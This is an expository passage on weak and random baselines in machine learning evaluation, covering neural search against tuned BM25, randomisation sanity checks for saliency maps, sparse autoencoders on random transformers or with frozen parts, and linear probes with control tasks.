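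Kharazmi and colleagues also corrected a common reading of the 2009 study, that search had made no progress at all. The study's charts mixed results for queries of a few words with results for long descriptions of what the user wanted, and the highest scores usually came from the long descriptions. When they looked only at short queries, they found that on two collections most of the published results beat the best score from the original competition. Search did improve in that decade, but the weak baselines make it hard to tell which papers improved it.

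Yang and colleagues did a similar test with neural networks. They used five networks to reorder the results of a well-tuned BM25 with RM3, and only one significantly improved the ranking, raising average precision from 0.303 to 0.315. The paper that introduced this network had reported a gain about twice as large, from 0.255 to 0.279, over a weaker baseline. The test used one software package's versions of the networks and little training data, so the other four might have done better under different conditions.

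### When neural search beat the strong baseline

Lin's essay came out in December 2018, two months after Google released BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of ordinary text before being trained for any specific task. In January 2019 two researchers applied BERT to MS MARCO, a test in which a system must find the passage that answers a question typed into Bing. A system gets 1 point if it ranks the right passage first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on down to tenth place. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) reports that BM25 averaged 0.165 and the best system on 2 January averaged 0.281. Five days later BERT reached 0.359, and at least two other teams confirmed its effectiveness within weeks.

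MS MARCO has about 500,000 training examples, and Lin's doubts had been about tasks with far fewer. But his group soon got good results on news articles too. *Simple Applications of BERT for Ad Hoc Document Retrieval* (Yang, Zhang and Lin, 2019) dealt with BERT's input length limit by scoring each sentence separately and combining the scores. A year after his essay, Lin wrote a second for the same newsletter, *The neural hype, justified!*, to "publicly recant my heretical beliefs".

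The scores on Robust04 show what had changed. They come from slightly different set-ups, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method | Year | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry in the original competition | 2004 | 0.333 |
| Best result in the 109 papers collected by Yang and colleagues | 2009 | 0.369 |
| Best neural model in one of the papers Lin criticised | 2018 | 0.272 |
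| BM25 with RM3, tuned by Lin | 2018 | 0.299 |
| BERT, used by Yang, Zhang and Lin | 2019 | 0.328 |
| T5, used by Nogueira and colleagues | 2020 | 0.384 |

BERT beat the tuned baseline in 2019 but not the record from ten years before. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin broke that record in 2020 in *Document Ranking with a Pretrained Sequence-to-Sequence Model*, using T5, a larger language model from Google, to reorder the results of BM25 with RM3. Average precision rose from 0.290 to 0.384, although they had trained T5 only on MS MARCO, not on Robust04. T5 had an advantage over the keyword methods because it read a full sentence about what the user wanted, while they got only a few keywords. Nogueira and colleagues also acknowledge that T5 may have beaten BERT only because it is bigger.

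Pretraining on ordinary text did not always remove the need for training examples. When Nogueira and colleagues trained a small version of BERT on only 2,000 examples from MS MARCO, it scored 0.127, below BM25's 0.184. A small T5 trained on the same number of examples scored 0.238. The new models were also slow to run. Keyaki (2022), in a Japanese commentary on Lin's recantation, notes that BERT takes 100 to 1,000 times as long as BM25 to answer a query.

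Lin withdrew his doubts about neural search in general, but the earlier networks were no better than he had said. In 2020 another group tested a larger set of them with different code and again found that most could not beat a good keyword search when training data was limited. The breakthrough came from a new kind of model, built by language researchers who had not written the papers he criticised. It beat the strong baselines that those papers had avoided, by a margin that other teams could easily reproduce.

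### Why rivals stay weak

Similar faults have turned up in fields that share few researchers. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao et al., 2021) reviewed 107 surveys of evaluation failures across machine learning, including computer vision, language processing and reinforcement learning. It separates failures within a single test, such as poor baselines or repeated use of the same test data, from results that fail to carry over to other tasks. A strong baseline helps only with failures within a test.

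The problem persists in newer models. In a 2025 *Nature Methods* paper, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared simple baselines with seven deep-learning models that predict how a cell's gene activity will change when researchers alter one or two genes. Five of the seven were large models pretrained on data from many cells. For two genes, one baseline added up the effects of altering each gene alone. None of the seven models did better than the simple baselines.

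One likely cause of weak baselines is the pressure to beat earlier methods in order to get published. Lin wrote that such a win is "pretty much a prerequisite" for a paper at the leading search conferences. Tuning the earlier method takes time, does little to help a researcher get a job or grant, and can only make the win smaller. Lin suspected unconscious bias more than dishonesty. Such bias could arise because researchers look for bugs when their own method scores poorly, but not when the baseline does, since a low baseline score looks like success.

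Reviewers could demand stronger baselines, but Armstrong and colleagues admitted that many current papers would not be publishable under the standards they proposed. The reviewers who would have to enforce those standards also write such papers. According to Lin, other researchers had cited their 2009 study more than 130 times by October 2018, but he still easily found new papers with weak baselines.

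Some proposed remedies try to make strong baselines easy to run instead of relying on researchers' goodwill. Armstrong and colleagues built a public database of results from search experiments so that anyone could look up the best score on a test. This works only if researchers use the same tests, and the 108 papers in their survey had used 83 variants. Lin's group maintains free software that runs a decent keyword search with a few copied commands, along with the scripts he used for tuning. This also addresses a problem he noticed, that programs described as implementations of BM25 can give substantially different results.

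## Testing an explanation method on a randomised network

Researchers can compare a method for explaining neural networks with an older method. They can also use a random baseline by running the same method on a copy of the network with random weights. If both networks get the same explanation, the explanation does not depend on what the original network learned.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made this idea into a standard test. Its example is a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If the explanations for that network match those for one trained on the true diagnoses, they can't be about the link between scans and diagnoses.

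### Saliency maps and edge detectors

A saliency map marks the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's output. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the classifier's score for "bird", say, would change if a pixel changed slightly. Several other methods modify the gradient:

- Guided backpropagation sets negative values to zero while it traces the gradient back through the network, which makes the picture cleaner.
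- Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two images.
- GradCAM uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer and gives a coarser map.

Judging saliency methods by how sensible their maps look is risky, even though nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary photo. Adebayo and colleagues showed that some saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture and uses no neural network. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in a map may therefore wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on the bird's shape.

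The first of the two tests replaced trained weights with random ones. One version started at the output and worked down towards the input, which took 17 steps for Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Another version randomised only one layer. The second test shuffled the training labels. Networks trained on these labels got more than 95% of the training images right by memorising them, but did no better than guessing on new images.

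Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from before and after randomisation in four ways: the rank correlation of the signed pixel values, the rank correlation of their absolute values, the correlation between the edge patterns in the two maps, and SSIM, which measures how similar two images are patch by patch. To check the scale, they compared real maps of 50 photos with random noise, and every average score was within 0.005 of zero.

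The plain gradient and GradCAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed. In one example, a network estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same map for this network as for one with completely random weights.

The result for integrated gradients and gradient-times-input depended on the measure. The bird was still visible in the explanations after several rounds of randomisation, and the correlation with the original explanations stayed high when the signs of the values were ignored. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

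Multiplying by the input can produce this pattern. Suppose a white digit covers a fifth of a black image, with white pixels worth 1 and black pixels worth 0. Each pixel gets two independent random gradients, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, and multiplying each gradient by the pixel's value gives two maps. Their expected correlation is 0, but it rises to about 0.58 if the signs are removed, because both maps are zero wherever the image is black.

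### Objections to the test

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed the multiplication from integrated gradients, which cut the SSIM between the original and randomised maps almost in half. Although the method can fail the test on photos, it passed with or without the multiplication on a BERT model trained to label sentences as positive or negative. Each word's score is a sum over the numbers that represent the word, so positive and negative values can cancel.

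Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. A map that highlights it may be right for both the trained network and a random network that responds to whatever is in the picture, so similar maps don't show that the method ignores the weights.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks for which they knew the correct map. In one task, each image combined two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photos for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. The plain gradient also passed, and they concluded that the test may be too weak to choose between such methods. Their evidence is mostly example maps. It shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network learned,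 but a user with an ordinary photo still can't tell whether it has done so.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test rewards noise. One of the factors in SSIM, for patches A and B of two maps, is

(2·cov(A, B) + c) / (var(A) + var(B) + c)

where c is a small constant. Random noise has an expected covariance of zero with any other map, so this factor is close to zero and the noise appears highly sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason the plain gradient passes.

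They also argued that a faithful map should sometimes change little. Randomising from the output downwards leaves the lower layers intact at first, and if those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of activations is ten times as strong as another of the same size. A theorem in the paper shows that if random weights give the strong group a positive total, the weak group's total will exceed it only about 3% of the time. In networks with "skip connections", which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, randomising one layer may barely alter the output. These arguments don't explain the X-ray result, because every weight in that network was random.

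Binder and colleagues then ran a different test on 1,000 ImageNet photos. They blurred the regions that each map rated most important and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients, although it had done worse on the randomisation test. Blurring is also an imperfect test because it creates images unlike those the network trained on. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the map, not to rank the methods that pass.

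Researchers still sometimes conclude too much when a method passes this test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier with built-in saliency maps and reports that the maps changed greatly when the network was randomised. It treats this as a sign that the classifier uses the highlighted regions, but maps of pure noise would also have changed.

### Automated scores for explanations

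A sparse autoencoder has too many latents for people to inspect, so researchers use language models to write and score explanations of them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes three stages. First, a model reads texts on which a latent is active and writes a description, such as "words about economic development". A model then uses the description to predict the latent's activity on other texts. Finally, researchers combine the scores of many latents into one figure for the whole SAE.

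OpenAI's original version from 2023 scored explanations of single neurons in a language model rather than latents. GPT-4 used an explanation to estimate how active the neuron would be, and the score was based on how well these estimates correlated with the neuron's real activity. The research group EleutherAI later made scoring about 150 times cheaper, partly by asking the model simpler questions. In "detection", the model picks out the texts that activate the latent. In "fuzzing", some words in each text are marked, and the model decides whether those words activate the latent.

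*Sparse Transformer* (2026) used detection to score individual neurons in a new kind of network. For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o mini wrote a description and then classified 20 new texts, half of which activated the neuron. Guessing would score 50%. An ordinary network that predicted text equally well scored 60.5%, and the new network scored 43% higher.

A score well above 50% shows that the description contains information about when the neuron or latent is active, but not that the network learned the pattern, which may already have been in the text.

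### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These models are transformers, which first convert each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The experiment compared five versions of each model.

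| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | Random, as before training | Random, as before training |
| Fully re-randomised | Random, with the learned mean and variance | Random, with the learned mean and variance |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Learned | Random, with the learned mean and variance |
| Control | New noise each time a token appears | Learned |

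Heap and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on each version of the network, using 100 million tokens of text. (Randomising part of the SAE rather than the network would test whether the SAE's own training matters.) They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the descriptions and did the fuzzing task.

In the largest model Heap and colleagues tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the AUROC curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of the random versions about as well as those of the trained one. In the smaller models where they checked, the results were similar with ten times as much training text and with dictionaries of different sizes. They repeated the experiment with several random seeds only on the smallest model.

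The scores did distinguish trained from random networks in some cases. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low, and an earlier Anthropic study found that such scores clearly separated trained from random single-layer transformers. Another group found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because many of its concepts have their own rare words, such as "serendipitous", whereas a useful chess concept may not be rare.

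An SAE trained on a random network can find latents that respond to a single token. One latent from the step-0 version of the largest model responded to the word "papers" and was described that way. Another, from the fully re-randomised version, responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but the language model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A latent can therefore receive an impressive description even if it responds to only one token.

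To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens. The entropy is 0 for a latent that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. It rose in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay lower in the random ones. Only the trained models had latents with both high entropy and high scores. These latents are better candidates for learned concepts, but the average score doesn't distinguish them from single-token latents.

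### Why random networks give readable latents

Heap and colleagues offer two possible causes. One is that the input is already sparse: of all the things a text could mention, it mentions only a few. Suppose z is a long list of possible features, nearly all zero for a given text, and a matrix D compresses it into a shorter list of numbers x:

x = Dz + noise

If a random layer multiplies x by a matrix W, the result is

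Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

The same few features are still active, but they have new directions, which an SAE can learn just as it would have learned the old ones. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, but in a small simulation the sparse structure appeared to remain after those too.

The other possibility is that random networks create sparse structure themselves. When Heap and colleagues fed Gaussian noise into a small random network, an SAE could represent the output almost as sparsely as when the input was sparse. They leave open which cause matters more. The control suggests that sparse activations alone would not produce a high score, because a description can predict a latent's activity only if that activity depends on the text.

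They claim that a high average score isn't evidence that SAEs have found something the model learned, but not that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. They recommend routinely reporting results on random networks.

Other measures may be more informative. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested SAEs for image models. Its scores for how well latents match labelled concepts fell clearly when an untrained SAE or random activations replaced the trained SAE, while two existing scores hardly changed.

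Researchers can also check whether a latent reappears when they retrain the SAE. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same activations from GPT-2, changing only the random seed. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. The latents that almost never reappeared mostly responded to punctuation and fragments of words, and removing them did little harm to GPT-2's predictions. Retraining can therefore separate some latents that affect the model's predictions from others that merely have plausible descriptions.

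### What a pass leaves open

A single random network could score unusually high or low by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing the method on many and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (number of random networks + 1)

With 20 random networks, all scoring lower, p is 1/21, or 0.048.

The result also depends on what the researcher randomises. In one of the paper's experiments, a linear model predicted the locations of places from a small Pythia model's activations. The embeddings of the place names alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in location, and a linear model could still recover about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. A researcher who compared the trained model only with guessing would have attributed its whole score to the later layers. Only the trained model's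 final layers clearly outperformed the random layers, and by much less than they outperformed guessing.

Even passing the test convincingly shows only that the explanation depends on the network's weights. A program that used the weights to seed a random-number generator and output the result as a saliency map would also pass, although its maps would be useless as explanations.

Several incompatible explanations can also pass the test. *Dead Salmons* gives the example of a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The signal could be explained as travelling through A, through B, or through both. All three explanations predict every output correctly, so comparing their accuracy with that on random networks can't show which is right. Researchers can find out by changing the units directly. If the input is 0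 and they force B to 1, the output becomes 1, which the A-only explanation fails to predict. Forcing A to 1 instead rules out the B-only explanation.

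## Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Researchers can randomise part of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of the network. If an SAE with random parts scores as well as an ordinary one, the score is not evidence that training found the right latents.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a decoder, which stores each latent's direction. For a list of activations x, the SAE calculates

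z = f(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here z lists the latents' levels of activity, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The encoder compares x with each row of the matrix E, and each column of D is one latent's direction. The function f sets most of the levels to zero. Training adjusts E, D and the constants b and c to reduce the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the activity levels times λ, a number the researcher chooses. A higher λ pushes the SAE to use fewer latents.

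Newer designs limit the number of active latents more directly. The TopK design in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) keeps the k most active latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct the activations from just the first part of its dictionary, which encourages it to put general concepts there.

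The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation. The loss rewards accurate, sparse reconstruction but has no term for concepts. SAE researchers hope that the best sparse reconstruction will use the same directions as the network.

### Recovering known features

Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions, or features, in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features with varying strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so their settings matched the data.

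A feature counted as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the direction of at least one latent. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 features, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, although each of these methods explained about 67% of the variance.

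In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common.

The recovered features cover more of the data than those low percentages suggest. If they were exactly the most common features, the 7% to 9% recovered would account for 50% to 59% of all the times a feature appears, and TopK's 43% would account for about 99%. This doesn't help someone looking for a rare behaviour. Differences in frequency also can't explain the first result, where all features were equally common. TopK's success there shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other designs reconstructed the activations fairly well with the wrong directions.

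Real features also depend on one another, since a text about golden retrievers is also about dogs. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where some features can appear only together with a more general one. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit what the earlier ones have not yet reconstructed, had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations better and recovered the features worse.

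Imperfect directions can still be much better than random ones. In another synthetic test, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) started a slower dictionary-learning algorithm from a trained TopK decoder. The recovery score, where 1 is perfect, began at 0.87 and reached 0.94 within five rounds. When the algorithm started from a random dictionary, the score began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level.

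### Freezing the encoder or the decoder

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations, mainly from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. This layer has 2,304 numbers per token, and their SAEs had 73,728 latents. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- In the *frozen decoder*, each latent has a random direction that never changes. The encoder still learns when to activate it.
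- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions start out random and can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- In the *frozen encoder*, the patterns that activate the latents are random and fixed. Training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They measured explained variance and ran three other tests. For interpretability, they used the detection task with 50 activating and 50 other texts for each latent. In sparse probing, they picked the one latent that best separated texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and used it to classify new texts. Causal editing starts from a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replaces some latents' levels with their levels for Tokyo. A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language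 Parisians speak as French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents per token.

| SAE | Explained variance | Interpretability | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
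| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline comes that close on all three tests, and choosing the best baseline for each test favours the baselines.

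Guessing would score 0.5 on interpretability and sparse probing, so the fairer comparison is each method's gain above 0.5. The best baseline achieves about 93% of the trained SAE's gain on interpretability (0.37 of 0.40) and 86% on probing (0.19 of 0.22). On probing, the soft-frozen decoder achieves 72% of the gain and the frozen encoder 62%.

Causal editing needs a different floor because an edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, failing the first half of the test and passing the second. On the larger Llama-3-8B, one version of the frozen decoder explained none of the variance in any of its three training runs but still scored 0.485 on average. Fully trained SAEs scored only about 0.53 on that model and 0.51 on a later layer of Gemma. The baselines nearly matched them there, mainly because editing hardly worked with any SAE. If the floor on Gemma's middle layer is also 0.485,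 the frozen decoder keeps only about 29% of the trained SAE's gain over it.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained each SAE three times and tested the differences for significance. Their 30 comparisons covered two SAE designs, three layers from two models and five versions of the baselines. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing. On editing, it significantly beat the fully frozen versions in 20 of 24 comparisons but never the soft-frozen decoder. With only three runs of each SAE, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs perform equally well.

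### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder accounts for the closest matches on interpretability and editing, but it is much less random than its name suggests. Suppose r is a latent's random starting direction. At the limit of 0.8, training can move it to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. (The 0.6 follows from Pythagoras, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.) Training can choose u freely, so it can bring the latent to a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any feature.

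Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Among 73,728 random directions, the one closest to a given feature would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with it.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a soft-frozen latent can point exactly at an arbitrary feature is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. This calculation is correct, but latents can represent a feature together without any of them pointing exactly at it. Suppose ten latents have the same u and are equally active. Their learned parts add up to a length of 6. Their random parts are nearly at right angles to one another, so they add up to only about 0.8 × √10, or 2.5. The sum has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the feature.

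Another experiment in the paper tightened the limit. The table also includes the frozen decoder with uniformly random directions, which is equivalent to a limit of 1.

| Minimum similarity to the start | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | – | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
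| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues point out that probing and editing scores fall only slightly as the limit rises from 0.80 to 0.95. Removing the last bit of freedom lowers explained variance by 0.26 and the editing score by 0.12, far more than all the earlier tightening did. Evidently, a small learned part is enough to produce much of the performance.

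The frozen decoder in the main results is also only partly random. Its directions came from a distribution with the same covariance as Gemma's activations, so they favoured the directions in which the activations vary most. This raised its explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57.

### Tests that ignore the decoder

Freezing the decoder did not hurt probing the way it hurt editing. Probing and interpretability scores depend only on when each latent is active. The encoder determines this, and it was still trained in both decoder baselines.

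Chanin (2026) demonstrated this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by shuffling a trained SAE's decoder directions among its latents. Probing accuracy with the best five latents went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the interpretability score stayed at 0.790. The editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and scores on two tests that delete latents also fell sharply. All three of these tests depend on the decoder. An SAE with a random decoder can therefore score well on probing and interpretability because its encoder has learned something. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder may only have learned to select from a large set of random directions, and these scores cannot rule that out.

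The frozen encoder is a better baseline for claims about what activates a latent. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, while the trained SAE's average score was 0.90.

Chanin's paper comes closest to a published reply to Korznikov and colleagues, although he describes his work as complementary to theirs. He also built an SAE with a random encoder and a random decoder, using a threshold that gave it the same number of active latents as the trained SAE. It scored clearly lower than the trained SAE on every test. Its scores were 0.744 against 0.858 on probing with five latents, 0.694 against 0.790 on interpretability, and 0.291 against 0.697 on editing.

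The two papers' measurements are more similar than their conclusions. When probing uses five latents, Chanin's random SAE achieves 68% of the trained SAE's gain over guessing, and Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoder achieves 66%. A random SAE can do this well because the test picks the best latents from tens of thousands, and some will correlate with almost any property by chance. Chanin warns that a casual reader could mistake such an SAE for a weak but meaningful one.

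He also found that some of the tests are too noisy to settle close comparisons. When he repeated the one-latent probing test on the same SAE, the scores varied so much that two single scores would have to differ by 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller, though averaging over three runs reduces the noise. Another popular test measures how well deleting latents removes a bias from a classifier, such as guessing people's professions from their gender. On synthetic data, an SAE with the exact true features scored lower on this test than 11 of 35 trained SAEs, so a tie on such a test is little evidence about the quality of either SAE.

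### A narrower conclusion

In February 2026, the first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that SAEs in their current state "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In an accompanying comment, the researchers called SAEs "barely better than random baselines". The revised version has the same headline scores but concludes only that current tests cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues now call their work a critique of evaluation and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The first abstract also said that SAEs recover only 9% of true features, but the revised abstract limits this claim to three of the four designs.

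The evidence supports the narrower claim much better. If a random SAE scores nearly the same as a trained one, the score is poor evidence that the trained SAE's latents are right, though they may still be. A harder test could distinguish the two SAEs.

Trained SAEs outperform random ones on some tasks. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used SAE latents to find the same item in two different notations, such as a mathematical statement written for two proof-checking programs. They gave rare latents more weight, ranked the candidates by similarity and scored the rankings much as in MS MARCO, with 1 for a correct first choice. A random dictionary with the same size and sparsity did worse than the trained SAE on every task. The gap was modest when the notations were similar (0.865 against 0.961) and much larger for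 a pair of very different notations (0.146 against 0.661). The random dictionary also did worse than the model's raw activations on every task, so the learned directions clearly mattered here.

### Testing newer designs and longer training

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design, with the same data and settings. Other work has begun to use random decoders as controls. For example, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses five SAEs with random decoders alongside five ordinary ones.

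*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) tested a newer design, the archetypal SAE, against a different simple baseline. Ordinary SAEs learn somewhat different dictionaries each time they are trained. Archetypal SAEs are more consistent. They start every run from the same directions, the centres of clusters in the data, and they also require each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which is supposedly what makes them consistent. Ordinary SAEs given the same start were even more consistent. On the small language model Pythia-160m, the distance between dictionaries from different runs was 0.20 for ordinary SAEs with random starts, 0.17 for archetypal SAEs and 0.11 for ordinary SAEs with the shared start. The shared start therefore explains the consistency, and the weighted-average requirement seems to have reduced it.

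Some trained SAEs may resemble random ones because their training stopped too early. Korznikov and colleagues found that one of their SAEs had reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, close to its final 0.86, while most of its directions had barely moved. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu studied SAEs on a small transformer trained to do arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, when dictionaries from different runs were still no more alike than random ones. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs might likewise have beaten the frozen baselines by a wider margin with more training.

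Even after long training, two SAEs may represent the same thing with different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual latents that rarely reappear from one SAE to another still tend to lie in regions of the activation space that do reappear. A researcher who relies on one such latent may be relying on an arbitrary direction within a real region.

### Random latents as a control

Researchers can check a claim about one latent by comparing that latent with others chosen at random from the same SAE. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* used this comparison on a small network that forecasts implied volatility, the size of future price swings that option prices suggest. The usual methods found five groups of latents that matched known financial concepts and reappeared when the SAE was retrained.

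The study then tested whether the network used these concepts by patching, which means changing a latent's level and measuring how much the forecast moves. Changing almost any latent moves the forecast a little, so the study compared each group's effect with that of randomly chosen latents.

Only the group that tracked how far an option's agreed price is from the current market price had a larger effect than the random latents, at 4.49 times the baseline. On their own, the other four groups had no more effect than random latents, even though linear models could partly predict most of the corresponding concepts from the SAE's latents. One of the four, which tracked how much implied volatility had recently differed between options with different agreed prices, interacted with the first group more strongly than random pairs of latents interact with each other. There was no sign that the network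 relied on the remaining three groups for its forecasts.

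## Linear probes as a method to check and as a rival to beat

A linear probe can score well because the activations make a property easy to read, or because the probe itself learned the task from its labelled examples. Probes need little compute and are often very accurate, so researchers use them as a baseline that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) should beat.

### Probes on untrained networks

Much of the early work on this problem came from research on grammar. A typical probe takes a network's activations for one word and predicts that word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained such probes on several language networks and on an untrained one with random weights. Probes on the untrained network scored only 3 percentage points below those on the best trained network for parts of speech, and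 8 points below on a harder task with 1,327 grammatical categories.

When Zhang and Bowman trained the probes on only 1% of the labelled sentences, probes on the untrained network were less accurate than probes on any trained network, and less accurate even than always giving each word its most common label. They suspected that the untrained network's outputs keep traces of neighbouring words, so a probe with enough examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which labels. To test this, they trained probes to identify the neighbouring words, and the probes on the untrained network did best.

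### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and randomised the labels. In their control task, each distinct word gets a random part of speech, so if "dog" gets "verb", it counts as a verb in every sentence. The network can't have learned these assignments, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The random labels occur about as often as the real ones, so the labels are equally hard to guess in both tasks.

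They then calculated the probe's *selectivity*:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their results for ELMo, a language model from 2018. The multilayer probes pass the activations through one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units before making a prediction. The last two probes first compress the activations into ten numbers.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
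|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, ten numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, ten units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

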